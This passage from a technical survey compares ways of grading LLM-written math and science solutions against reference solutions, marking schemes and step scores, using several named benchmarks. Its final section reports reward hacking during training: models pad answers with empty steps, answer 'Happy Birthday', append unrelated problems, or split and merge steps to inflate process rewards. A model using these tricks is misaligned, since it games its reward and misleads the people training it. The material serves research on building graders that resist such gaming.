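5. It looks for errors in the attempt, including contradictions with the reference solution, and applies the scheme.

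If the forum has a solution to the rectangle problem by the alternative method, attempt A gets a scheme written for that method and no longer has to share results with the quadratic equation to earn credit. This improves on a single reference solution and resembles what Chen recommends.

However, the matching step must always choose one of the existing groups, so an attempt that uses a completely new method gets a scheme written for a different method. The step also gives priority to the opening, so an attempt that shares its first main step with one solution and its next three with another gets the scheme for the first solution.

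Another risk is that the grader could mark a correct attempt as wrong because it contradicts an incorrect reference. The grouping instructions say to keep forum posts even if they may be incorrect, while the grading instructions say to treat the chosen reference as guaranteed correct. Mahdavi and colleagues describe their references as correct but don't explain how they checked them.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of proofs written by language models. The first contains Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to 90 problems from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the competition's problems are chosen. Human evaluators marked these solutions on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The second set comes from MathArena, a platform that publishes human-marked solutions to problems from recent competitions. The researchers started with 385 solutions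 by various models to problems from the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), then removed most of those that scored 0.

The table gives the average error in points, the share of scores within one point of the human mark, and *quadratic weighted kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when the scores are identical. Kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

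| Grader | MathArena: error | Within 1 point | Kappa | Shortlist: error | Within 1 point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no reference | 2.32 | 32% | 0.36 | 1.76 | 50% | 0.43 |
| Nearest reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 29% | 0.42 | 1.58 | 51% | 0.55 |
| Nearest reference and scheme | 1.49 | 63% | 0.67 | 1.26 | 66% | 0.70 |
| Scheme weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 67% | 0.72 | 1.19 | 69% | 0.72 |
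| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 63% | 0.73 | 1.20 | 68% | 0.71 |
| Both kinds of scheme combined | 1.50 | 61% | 0.68 | 1.36 | 63% | 0.64 |

The single-prompt grader is a weak baseline. Its error on MathArena was 2.32, whereas giving every solution the average human mark would produce an error of 1.87. The grader can still tell good proofs from bad ones, but it almost never gives less than 3 points, even to worthless attempts. Adding the nearest reference solution hardly changed the error on MathArena, while adding a marking scheme reduced it by about a third. Running the same grader several times and averaging the scores mostly didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come simply from more computation.

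Every version that uses a reference solution chooses the one nearest to the attempt. This choice should help alternative methods more than any other part of the design, but Mahdavi and colleagues don't compare it with using the same reference for every attempt, so the results don't show how much it contributes.

The milestone version is meant to make the marking scheme independent of the method. Under its instructions, milestones should be results that any solution would need, described without naming a technique. For example, a milestone should be "derive a constraint on the key ratios" rather than "set up a quadratic equation". In the rectangle problem, this would rule out credit for the quadratic in t, but perhaps not for finding the sides, which is a result rather than a technique. The milestones still come from a reference solution, so the grader can misjudge what is necessary in the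 same way as ExpRL's judge.

Milestones lowered the error compared with the plain scheme, but so did weighting the main steps by difficulty, which leaves the scheme just as tied to its method. The lower error is therefore weak evidence that milestones make the grader fairer to proofs that use other methods.

### Changing what the grader sees

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, varied the materials more systematically. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem, and experts with olympiad or similar experience marked the proofs. The researchers told the experts to use the scheme as a guide to the expected solution and to give appropriate credit to valid alternatives.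 When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Six language models then marked the proofs with four different sets of materials. The table gives their average error in points.

| Grader | Problem only | Reference | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
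| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

As in the RefGrader experiments, the marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Without either, the o3 grader gave poor proofs an average of 1.7 points more than it did with both. It had particular trouble judging partial progress on problems it couldn't solve itself. It gave one proof 7 points without the scheme and reference solution, but only 1 point with them, because it noticed that a key inequality fails.

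Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. But this comparison also changes the instructions. With only the scheme, the grader had to follow it exactly. With both, the instructions told it to treat the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". They also contain a policy for alternative methods:

- The grader should match each step to a scheme item with the same logical role and award the points for that item.
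- It shouldn't deduct points just because a proof changes the order, uses different lemmas or takes a correct shortcut.
- It shouldn't penalize a proof for omitting a step that the alternative method makes unnecessary.

Ma and colleagues also gave three of the graders both documents with strict instructions to follow the scheme. o3's error was then 1.10, about the same as the 1.07 it had with the scheme alone. Its improvement to 0.96 therefore seems to come from the flexible instructions rather than the reference solution. Qu and colleagues likewise found no benefit from giving QED-Nano's grader a reference solution in addition to the marking scheme.

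Strict instructions reduced the error for the other two graders. The next table also gives the *bias*, the average number of points by which the grader's score exceeds the human mark, and a rank correlation that measures how well the grader orders the proofs of each problem.

| Grader and instructions | Error | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3, strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
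| o4-mini, flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini, strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |

Strict instructions lowered every grader's scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This made the two graders that had been too generous more accurate and made o3, which had been almost exactly right, less accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reliably match alternative steps to a marking scheme, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. The general drop in scores is a simpler explanation, since it could have changed the graders' accuracy in this way even if none of the proofs used an alternative method.

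The rank correlation is more relevant to training with GRPO, which compares only attempts at the same problem. By this measure, flexible instructions were better for all three graders. The advantage is small, and each problem has only three proofs to rank, but this result gives some reason to prefer flexible instructions even for graders whose error is lower with strict ones.

According to the experts who evaluated the generated schemes, partial credit still usually followed the steps of the official solution and missed other approaches that lead to weaker but meaningful results. For one 2024 USEMO problem, Chen's official scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, by whatever method, while the generated schemes gave points for steps of the official solution. A student who proved a good bound in another way would earn points under Chen's scheme but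 perhaps none under the generated ones.

Agreement with a scheme can also conceal errors. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs that their best grader had graded inaccurately, and found that some got high scores because they had the sections and lemmas the grader expected from the scheme, although the central claim was false. The best grader takes the median of five o3 scores and has an error of 0.93. When it chose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labels proofs correct or incorrect and 4.62 for the best possible choices. It is useful for selecting proofs, but they had not yet used it to train a model.

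### Adding human review

MathArena's own marking of proofs relies more on people. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that for IMC 2025, a university competition with ten problems, the platform's experts wrote the marking schemes by hand and marked the solutions themselves. For Putnam 2025 and Miklós Schweitzer 2025, the official juries marked the models' solutions. The Schweitzer jury didn't know that a language model had written the solutions it marked.

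A panel of language models first marked the solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2026, and the team then reviewed every solution manually. The team considered language model judges too biased to use alone, partly because they tend to favour their own output. Manual review means that a person, somewhat like Chen's problem captain, can overrule the marking scheme when it doesn't fit an alternative method.

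This is practical for a six-problem competition but not for a training run, which may need scores for hundreds of thousands of attempts. The USAMO results also provide little information about partial credit. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, scored 98%, so nearly all its proofs must have been complete or close to it. A marker who reads a complete proof by an unusual method only has to check that it is correct.

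### When an alternative method is unfinished

An unfinished proof is harder to grade than a finished one because the grader also has to judge whether the method would have worked. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a grader who can solve a problem one way may still be unable to tell how much progress an attempt has made using another method.

Their instructions for grading with a scheme include a harsh rule: "Incomplete alternative main steps receive no credit, even if the core insight is correct." The wording appears deliberate, since the rule is titled "Burden of Completeness" and the sentence before it requires students to develop alternative steps fully. By contrast, an unfinished main step from the reference solution earns points for each sub-step that the student completes.

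The rectangle problem shows the difference. Suppose the scheme gives 1 point each for the sum of the sides, their product, the quadratic, and its roots, and 3 points for getting the diagonal from the sides. Two attempts write l + w = 10 and lw = 24. The *quadratic attempt* then adds t² − 10t + 24 = 0, the *identity attempt* adds d² = (l + w)² − 2lw, and both stop there.

| Marking rule | Quadratic attempt | Identity attempt |
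|---|---|---|
| RefGrader, with this scheme | 3 | at most 2 |
| Ma and colleagues, strict | 3 | 2 |
| Ma and colleagues, flexible | 3 | 2 or more, depending on what the grader considers equivalent |
| USEMO practice | usually at most 2 | the captain decides, usually at most 2 |

The identity attempt is closer to the answer because only a substitution and a square root remain. Under RefGrader's rule, it gets nothing for the identity. Its score is 2 points if the grader counts the sum and product as steps of the reference method, and 0 if the grader treats them as part of an unfinished alternative step.

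The flexible instructions are more lenient but incomplete. They work well for a finished proof, which should get 7 points whichever steps it skips. For the identity attempt, the grader has to decide which item has the same logical role as the identity, and the instructions don't settle this. The grader could argue that the identity replaces the search for the sides and deserves the 2 points that remain for the quadratic and the roots, or that it belongs to the final calculation and deserves 1 point.

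In RefGrader's version without a scheme, the grader must judge alternative methods strictly on their own merits, using a general scale that gives 4 points for a central insight with significant work still missing. The identity attempt would probably score well on that scale. However, this version was much less accurate overall than the versions with a scheme, because it tended to give too many points to attempts that made little progress.

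A reasonable argument for RefGrader's rule is that the reference method leads to a solution, so the quadratic attempt is certainly on a path that works. An unfamiliar method may be a dead end, and a language model can easily write a confident opening for one. USEMO's treatment of unfinished coordinate calculations rests on a similar concern. But USEMO also limits most unfinished solutions to 2 points, so a student who loses credit for an alternative method usually loses little. RefGrader's schemes can give several points for an unfinished reference method, so the choice of method can affect the score more.

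If a trainer used such scores as rewards, GRPO could train the model strongly away from the identity over even a one-point difference, at the stage when the model has found the identity but can't yet finish the solution.

It is unknown how often RefGrader's rule lowers an attempt's score. Choosing the nearest of many solutions should make unfamiliar methods less common. The same prompt also lets the grader give partial credit for useful sub-steps from a failed branch, which works against the rule. The paper includes only one prompt for grading with a scheme, so the milestone version presumably uses it too, although different methods are supposed to earn equal credit under its schemes.

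### What average error leaves out

Neither Mahdavi and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report grading error separately for proofs that use a method outside the marking scheme, though Ma and colleagues do break down their results by topic, proof quality and the model that wrote the proof. Xiang and colleagues do not report it separately either in their test of ExpRL's judge.

A grader's average agreement with human markers doesn't show how well it grades alternative methods. Suppose 5% of the proofs in ProofBench, about 22, use an alternative method. A grader that is wrong by an average of 3 points on those proofs and 0.85 on the rest would have the same overall average error as a grader that is wrong by an average of 0.96 points on every kind of proof. But the first grader would often mistake a good alternative proof for a mediocre one.

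A useful comparison would also separate complete proofs from incomplete ones, because a grader could give full marks to every complete alternative proof but none to incomplete ones, which are the attempts partial credit is meant for.

The human marks used as a standard may also be biased toward the marking scheme. The experts who marked ProofBench saw the generated scheme, the reference solutions and, optionally, a language model's assessment. Their instructions allowed for alternative methods, but a scheme that lists one method may still have affected how much progress they saw in another. If an expert and an automated grader undervalue an idea equally because they use the same scheme, comparing their marks will not reveal the error.

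There is evidence that using the experts' scheme helps a grader match their marks. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. With a scheme written by o3, the error was 1.20. The new schemes may have been worse, but part of the original scheme's benefit probably came from helping the grader predict how the experts divided the points. To find out whether a grader is fair to other methods, experts would have to mark the alternative proofs without that scheme, or with one written for each proof's method.

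## Studies of how step scores depend on the chosen reference

A benchmark can store several reference solutions for one problem, so that an attempt doesn't have to resemble any particular one. How much this helps attempts that use alternative methods depends on how the benchmark scores matches and how it handles conflicts between references.

### Precision and recall

Most step scores are a form of precision or recall. *Precision* is the share of the attempt's own steps that pass some test, and *recall* is the share of the reference points that the attempt covers:

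precision = steps that pass / steps in the attempt

recall = reference points covered / reference points in total

Precision can measure whether steps are sound or whether they match the reference solution. StructReward's match term measures precision by matching, and the plain count of reference points is a form of recall.

An attempt can easily score high on precision or recall alone. One that makes a single true statement has perfect precision, and one that lists every plausible intermediate value can have high recall. Benchmarks therefore often combine the two measures in the *F1 score*, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

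The next table shows these measures for the rectangle problem, using soundness as the test for precision. Attempts A and B come from the theory section. The short attempt uses the reference method but contains only "the sides are 4 and 6" and "d = 2√13".

| Attempt | Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alternative method | right | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 |
| B: reference method, slip at the end | wrong | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
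| Short attempt, reference method | right | 2/2 | 2/5 | 0.57 |

The wrong attempt gets the highest F1 and the short attempt gets the lowest, although the short one uses the reference method and makes no mistake. Its recall is low because recall divides by the number of points in the reference solution. A model that can factor the quadratic without writing it down loses credit for a step it didn't need to show. Low recall can mean that an attempt is incomplete, uses another method, or is just brief.

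### Taking the best match

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces StepSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics that combine text and images. Of these, 72 have a second reference solution and 14 have a third. Experts looked for alternative methods themselves and asked language models for ideas. They kept a solution only if it was correct and substantially different from the others.

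StepSTEM compares an attempt with each reference solution separately and keeps the highest score. Each comparison has two parts:

- The *local score* pairs steps of the attempt with similar steps of the reference solution. For text, the pairs must follow the order of both solutions, but either solution can have steps without a partner.
- The *global score* is a form of recall. A judge decides which key points of the reference solution the attempt covers anywhere in its working.

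The combined score is the root mean square of the two, √((local² + global²)/2).

In the rectangle problem, a second reference solution by the alternative method might have the points l + w = 10, d² = 100 − 48 and d = 2√13. Attempt A's recall would then rise from 3/5 to 3/3, and A would overtake B. The short attempt would gain nothing, because it covers only one of the three new points.

The same rule applies in a published example with a harder problem, finding the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference solution calculates each mass's contribution separately, and the other uses the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4, working with an image generator, matched the first solution best and scored 0.65. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the second best and scored 0.70. Both were correct. Qwen3.5-122B partly followed the second solution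 but lost a component of the final vector, and scored 0.36.

According to the paper, the same attempt can receive substantially different scores against different references. A chart shows the gap between each model's best and worst match, but the paper gives no figures. It also reports no ranking based on a single reference, so it is unknown whether taking the best match changes the order of the models. The effect on the averages is probably modest, because even a 10-point gain on every problem with more than one reference would raise a model's overall average by only about 2.5 points.

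A gap between the best and worst match may reflect random scoring error rather than different methods in the references. Suppose an attempt fits two references equally well, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the higher score will exceed the lower one by 5.6 points and will be 2.8 points too high. With three references, the highest score will be about 4.2 points too high. Problems with more references would therefore look easier even if the extra references were no use. A better test would be to have experts identify the method of each attempt and check whether the best-matching reference uses the same one.

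### What correct attempts still lose

Even with the best match and a lenient judge, correct attempts miss some reference points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts covered 87% of the text points on average when the answer was right and 62% when it was wrong. GPT-5.4 with the image generator also covered 87% when it was right. The paper takes the higher scores of correct attempts as evidence that the measure captures the quality of reasoning. This is a reasonable reading of the averages, but they don't show why correct attempts missed 13% of the points, which could be due to brief working, unlisted methods or the judge's mistakes.

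The judge's instructions should already reduce the loss. Under them, a point counts as covered if a later result clearly implies it, or if the attempt reaches the same conclusion by a different valid derivation. When in doubt, the judge should give credit. These instructions work somewhat like Fu and colleagues' shortcut rule. In the rectangle problem, a generous judge might credit attempt A with the sides because they follow from the sum and the area, even though A never worked them out.

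Solutions without drawings lose much more. Images make up about 45% of the steps in the references, and a model that writes only text gets zero for them, so even perfect text would score only about 55 out of 100. The next table shows accuracy on the 269 problems with text answers alongside the combined step score over the whole benchmark.

| Model | Right answers | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with image generator | 33.2% | 71.5 |
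| Bagel | 4.8% | 47.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.4% | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text only | 38.3% | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text only | 38.3% | 37.9 |

Janus-Pro answered only one problem correctly but got a higher step score than the two most accurate models. This is partly deliberate, because StepSTEM tests reasoning with images and its instructions call for drawings. But the score is a misleading measure of whether a solution is sound. Using the best match among several references can't correct this when all of them include drawings.

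To check the benchmark against human judgment, three experts scored four models on 20 problems, and the paper reports that their scores rose and fell with the automatic ones. But the experts also scored by reference matching: they counted how many steps of a reference solution the attempt covered, in order from the start, before the first gap. Applied strictly to the original five reference points, this rule gives attempt A 1/5 because A skips the second point. The experts also used the best match among the references, so a second reference would restore A's marks. When no reference covers an attempt's method, the experts' scores could have the same bias as the automatic ones, so the agreement between them doesn't rule that bias out. The paper acknowledges that the scoring still needs to handle compressed and equivalent reasoning better.

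### Missing and mixed methods

Taking the best match helps only if one of the references uses the same method as the attempt. In StepSTEM, 211 of the 283 problems still have a single reference, including 29 of the 30 mathematics problems. Some of these problems may have only one sensible method, but failing to find another doesn't show that none exists. The search may also have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested alternative methods for the references and were later among the models tested.

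An attempt that combines methods from two references can also score lower than one that contains a mistake. Suppose a solution has two halves that meet at an intermediate result. Each half has four reference points and can use method X or method Y, and the two methods share only the last point of each half. One reference uses X throughout and the other uses Y throughout. An attempt that uses X and then Y covers five of the eight points in each reference, so its best recall is 5/8, even though every step appears in a reference. An attempt that follows one reference and gets only the last step wrong scores 7/8.

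Fixing this by writing additional complete solutions takes a lot of work. If a problem has three stages and two methods for each, a benchmark would need eight references to cover every combination. Choosing the best match separately for each stage would require only six partial solutions, provided that both methods for a stage lead to the same result. RefGrader groups solutions by their sequence of main steps, which creates a similar difficulty when a solution mixes methods.

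A scorer could also credit a step that appears in any reference. The attempt that uses X and then Y would then get full precision, but the scorer would also accept steps from two methods that don't fit together. It would still have to check whether each step follows from the previous ones.

### Averaging over prize-winning papers

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares an attempt with many references and averages the results. Its 18 problems come from two student contests in mathematical modelling, where teams choose their own assumptions and defend a recommendation. The benchmark scores the final numbers rather than the steps. It draws on 99 prize-winning papers, 94 of which report a usable result. Each problem has between 1 and 18 papers, which are weighted equally.

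The average rewards agreement with the majority. One problem is to determine whether momentum, the idea that success makes further success more likely, affects tennis matches. Ten of the eleven prize-winning papers conclude that the evidence supports it, but the eleventh, which was the benchmark's original reference, concludes the opposite. If this conclusion is the only scored item, the three scoring rules give very different results.

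| Model's conclusion | Original reference only | Average of 11 papers | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports momentum | 0 | 0.909 | 1 |
| Evidence does not support it | 1 | 0.091 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice between valid statistical tests rather than to the quality of the modelling. A defensible answer therefore gets a low average score if few teams chose it. The eleventh paper, which won a prize, would itself score 0.091. Wu and colleagues say they leave such split problems out of headline rankings, but their main results cover all 18 problems.

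Averaging offers some protection against a bad reference. If each of eleven references independently had a 5% chance of containing an error, there would be a 43% chance that at least one did. Best-match scoring would give full marks to an attempt that repeated that error, while averaging would give it little credit.

The benchmark had a real case of this. In a problem about a traditional dragon dance, the solver has to find how fast the head of a long chain of linked benches can move along a curve without any part exceeding 2 metres per second. The prize-winning paper used as the reference gave a speed that breaks this limit. Twelve models found the right speed and lost marks for it until an audit found the mistake. More references would have reduced the effect of the error, but checking the speed limit directly identifies the wrong answer regardless of which references are used. The benchmark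 now has such checks for every problem, and an answer that breaks a stated constraint scores 0.

Some apparent disagreements were only differences of scale. One paper reported an index of about 1,080 for a fish population, while models gave values between 0 and 1 for the same quantity. Removing two measures with incompatible units raised every model's score by 0.05 to 2.62 points. Step matching can have the same problem when two derivations define an intermediate quantity differently.

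### Scoring what the question asks for

A benchmark can avoid rewarding particular steps by giving credit only for requested results. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for theoretical physics. Its 106 problems have 504 sub-questions, each marked right or wrong. In 63 problems, the model has to derive published results, and in the other 43 it has to work out what happens when the conditions change. The benchmark has reference solutions but accepts equivalent derivations, which the grader has to recognize.

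This policy treats brief solutions more fairly, because a solution loses marks for an omission only if the question required the missing part. If the rectangle problem required only the diagonal, attempt A and the short attempt could both earn full marks. If it also required the sides, A would have to include them, but that requirement would be in the model's prompt.

The requested result can still restrict the method. One PHYRD problem requires deriving a theorem about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, from a formula in the problem statement, so stating the known theorem is not enough. Of the 31 sub-questions GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on the published results, 20 had incomplete or unsupported answers, a category that includes answers without the requested derivation. Strict marking is easier to justify here than in reference matching because the requirement is in the problem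 statement.

The five models answered between 80% and 88% of these sub-questions correctly but solved only 49% to 68% of the problems completely. Of the 133 incomplete responses, 78 missed only one sub-question. Qwen3.7-Max ranks above GLM-5.2 on sub-questions (84.3% against 82.3%) but below it on complete problems (52.4% against 54.0%). The gap on complete problems is one problem out of 63, so it is weak evidence of which model is better.

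### Two accepted treatments

Many medical cases have more than one correct choice. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify wrong steps in medical reasoning. It has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one altered chain of reasoning, and covers 14 types of error, one of which concerns multiple solutions. For early-stage cancer, for example, guidelines may support both surgery and focused radiotherapy, so a fair scorer should rate correct steps toward either treatment highly.

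The test measures a scorer's narrower ability to notice when a step wrongly treats one option as the only acceptable one. A model creates these errors by rewriting a step so that it dismisses the alternatives. The scorer doesn't have to rate a case for surgery and a case for radiotherapy equally, and the test set contains no such pair because each question has only one correct chain.

On the narrower task, a process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on similar data detected 96.8% of the 691 steps with this error and raised at least one false alarm on only 2.0% of the correct chains. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, found 85.7% of all wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the altered chains. A scorer like QwQ-32B would catch most dismissive steps but also reject most of a sound argument for either treatment.

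Wording may make some errors easier to find. A simple classifier given one step at a time, without the question, would rank a correct step above a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result covers all error types, so it doesn't show how much wording helps with dismissive steps.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced each question with an unrelated one while leaving the reasoning unchanged. Their trained model judged 96.7% of the steps the same way. The reasoning often repeats details about the patient, so the model may not need the question to judge many steps. But a detail missing from the reasoning can determine whether a second treatment is acceptable. A direct test would give the scorer sound arguments for both treatments for the same patient, then change a detail to rule one of them out.

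## Reports of training that went wrong

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model's score rises during training but its performance on the task stays the same or declines. Most detailed reports concern process reward models that score steps without a reference solution. Some of the causes also exist in reference matching, but others disappear when the score counts results from a fixed list.

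### Adding up step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added the scores of a process reward model to an outcome reward. The reward model's training labels came from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

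The model had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. In one published example, it was asked to find the tenth term of a number sequence and wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", then single words and an emoji. The reward model gave the early steps more than 0.9 each, and the whole attempt received a total reward of 146.42. The reward for a correct answer was 5, so six empty steps at 0.9 each would add more reward than solving the problem.

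Gao and colleagues propose two corrections. *Clipping* replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold, so steps that score at least η get 0 and the rest get a negative score. *Differencing*, which they call Delta, replaces each score rₖ with rₖ − rₖ₊₁, except that the last step gets 0 and the one before it keeps its score. With η = 0.8, a sequence of five invented scores changes as follows.

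| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Clipped | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Differenced | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Clipped, then differenced | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model inserts ten empty steps with scores of 0.9 before the last step, the raw total rises to 12.7, but the other three totals stay the same. The differences from any step onward add up to that step's score, so later padding can't make up for a weak step. The scores cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, but the score of the step just written remains, so shaping's guarantee about optimal policies doesn't apply.

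Both corrections together prevented the collapse, and the model reached 31.4%. The corrected step scores added little to outcome reward alone. Across six models, they changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always wrote its most likely next token. When the model sampled its answers, all six gained, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Reference matching is safe from this kind of padding if each reference point counts only once, but not if every step that resembles a reference step earns credit. Clipping would be a poor fit for reference matching, because valid steps outside the reference solution would get low scores, which clipping would turn into penalties.

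### Using the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that reinforcement learning should not maximize the sum of the step scores, as it normally does. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they typically rate each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin an argument. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too.

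Suppose an attempt has two planning steps followed by a mistake. The table uses invented scores to show the credit each step receives before the trainer subtracts an average.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Lowest-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what it will do | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Calculates wrongly | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Continues the calculation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

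Summing the step scores reinforces the planning and discourages the wrong calculation. The model can most easily improve on this attempt by planning and never calculating, and Cheng and colleagues observed models doing this. Under the lowest-score rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score and later steps get 0, so planning that leads to a mistake gets no reward.

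The software approximates this rule by weighting each score r in proportion to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1. In the example, the wrong step gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a reward model that had been trained on OpenAI's human step labels and was given no reference solution. When they used the sum of its scores as the reward, training collapsed at update 25. The average on five mathematics tests fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by update 80. When they used the lowest score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. They report an average of 49.3 for the lowest-score version and 48.3 for outcome reward, but the five scores they list for the lowest-score version also average 48.3, so the two methods tied.

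The lowest-score rule only delayed the reward hacking. Around update 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such a phrase doesn't depend on whether anything follows. Taking the minimum can't prevent this and may even encourage short answers, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Every run that used only step scores ended in reward hacking.

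Checking the final answer on 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3, 5 points higher than under outcome reward. One test, AMC 2023, accounts for 4.5 of those points, with a score of 82.5 compared with 60.0 under outcome reward.

Even this mixture failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with another model. The model began to produce long, repetitive attempts that still ended in a correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates. These attempts passed the answer check, and the reward model's training data had no examples of such repetition. A count of reference points wouldn't catch it either, because repeating a result neither raises nor lowers the score.

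An empty answer is less of a danger in reference matching, because it contains no reference points. The lowest-score rule works poorly in reference matching. It makes sense if a low score means an error, but there a low score can also mean that a step belongs to another method. A single such step would decide the value of a whole valid solution.

### Appending, splitting and merging

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways models exploited a process reward model that was a language model. Another model produced the training labels by checking each solution 16 times, with a majority vote deciding the label of each step. This required neither a reference solution nor a known answer. Rahman and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, turning the reward model's judgments into rewards in several ways.

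The simplest reward was 1 if the reward model classified the answer as correct and 0 otherwise. Within 50 to 100 updates, the training reward reached 1.0 while accuracy on the tests fell to nearly zero. The model would attempt the problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The model gave 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and still received the full reward from the reward model.

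Three format rules stopped the appending. An attempt scored 0 unless it contained exactly one answer section and exactly one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Comparing the steps with a reference solution would also have exposed this trick, since the matrix has nothing to do with the walk. But a model can still append guesses at intermediate results, much as models listed many possible values when Xie and colleagues used a loose test for sub-answers.

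*Splitting* appeared when the reward included the share of steps judged correct:

R = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × verdict

Here k of the attempt's n steps are correct, and the verdict is 1 or 0. Attempt B from the theory section has four correct steps out of five, so k/n = 4/5. Splitting each correct step into two raises k/n to 8/9 and the step part of the reward from 0.32 to about 0.36, although the mistake is still there. An attempt with no wrong steps gains nothing from splitting, because 5/5 and 10/10 are equal. But most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a difference of 0.04 into a large advantage.

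In Rahman and colleagues' example, the model solves a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. Both solutions reach the right answer. The longer one uses separate steps to introduce each number, convert it and simplify the result. It also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discards it two steps later, an error the shorter one doesn't make. Even if the reward model marked this as an error, 38 of the 39 steps (97%) would count as correct, compared with 95% for a 19-step solution with one error.

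The format rules applied during this run but didn't prevent the splitting. The formula performed worst of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Another formula reinforced only the correct steps of successful attempts and penalized only the wrong steps of failed ones. Without an additional penalty, it also led to more and more steps, because the reward model missed errors in long solutions.

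*Merging* resulted from a reward formula that gives each of an attempt's K steps +1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is wrong. Attempt B, with four correct steps and one wrong step, earns 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5. If the model presents the same work as a single step, it earns 1 whenever the reward model marks that step correct. The reward model often did so because it typically approved the first part of the merged step.

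Merging steps raises the reward even when there is no mistake to hide. The rewards for five correct steps add up to 5 × 1/5 = 1, the same as for one correct step, but the formula also subtracts the average over all steps in the group. With one attempt of each kind, that average is 2/6, or about 0.33. The single step then gets 1 − 0.33 = +0.67, and the five steps together get 5 × (0.2 − 0.33) = −0.67. Cheng and colleagues saw the same bias when they subtracted an average once per step, and their model ended up writing a single, extremely long step.

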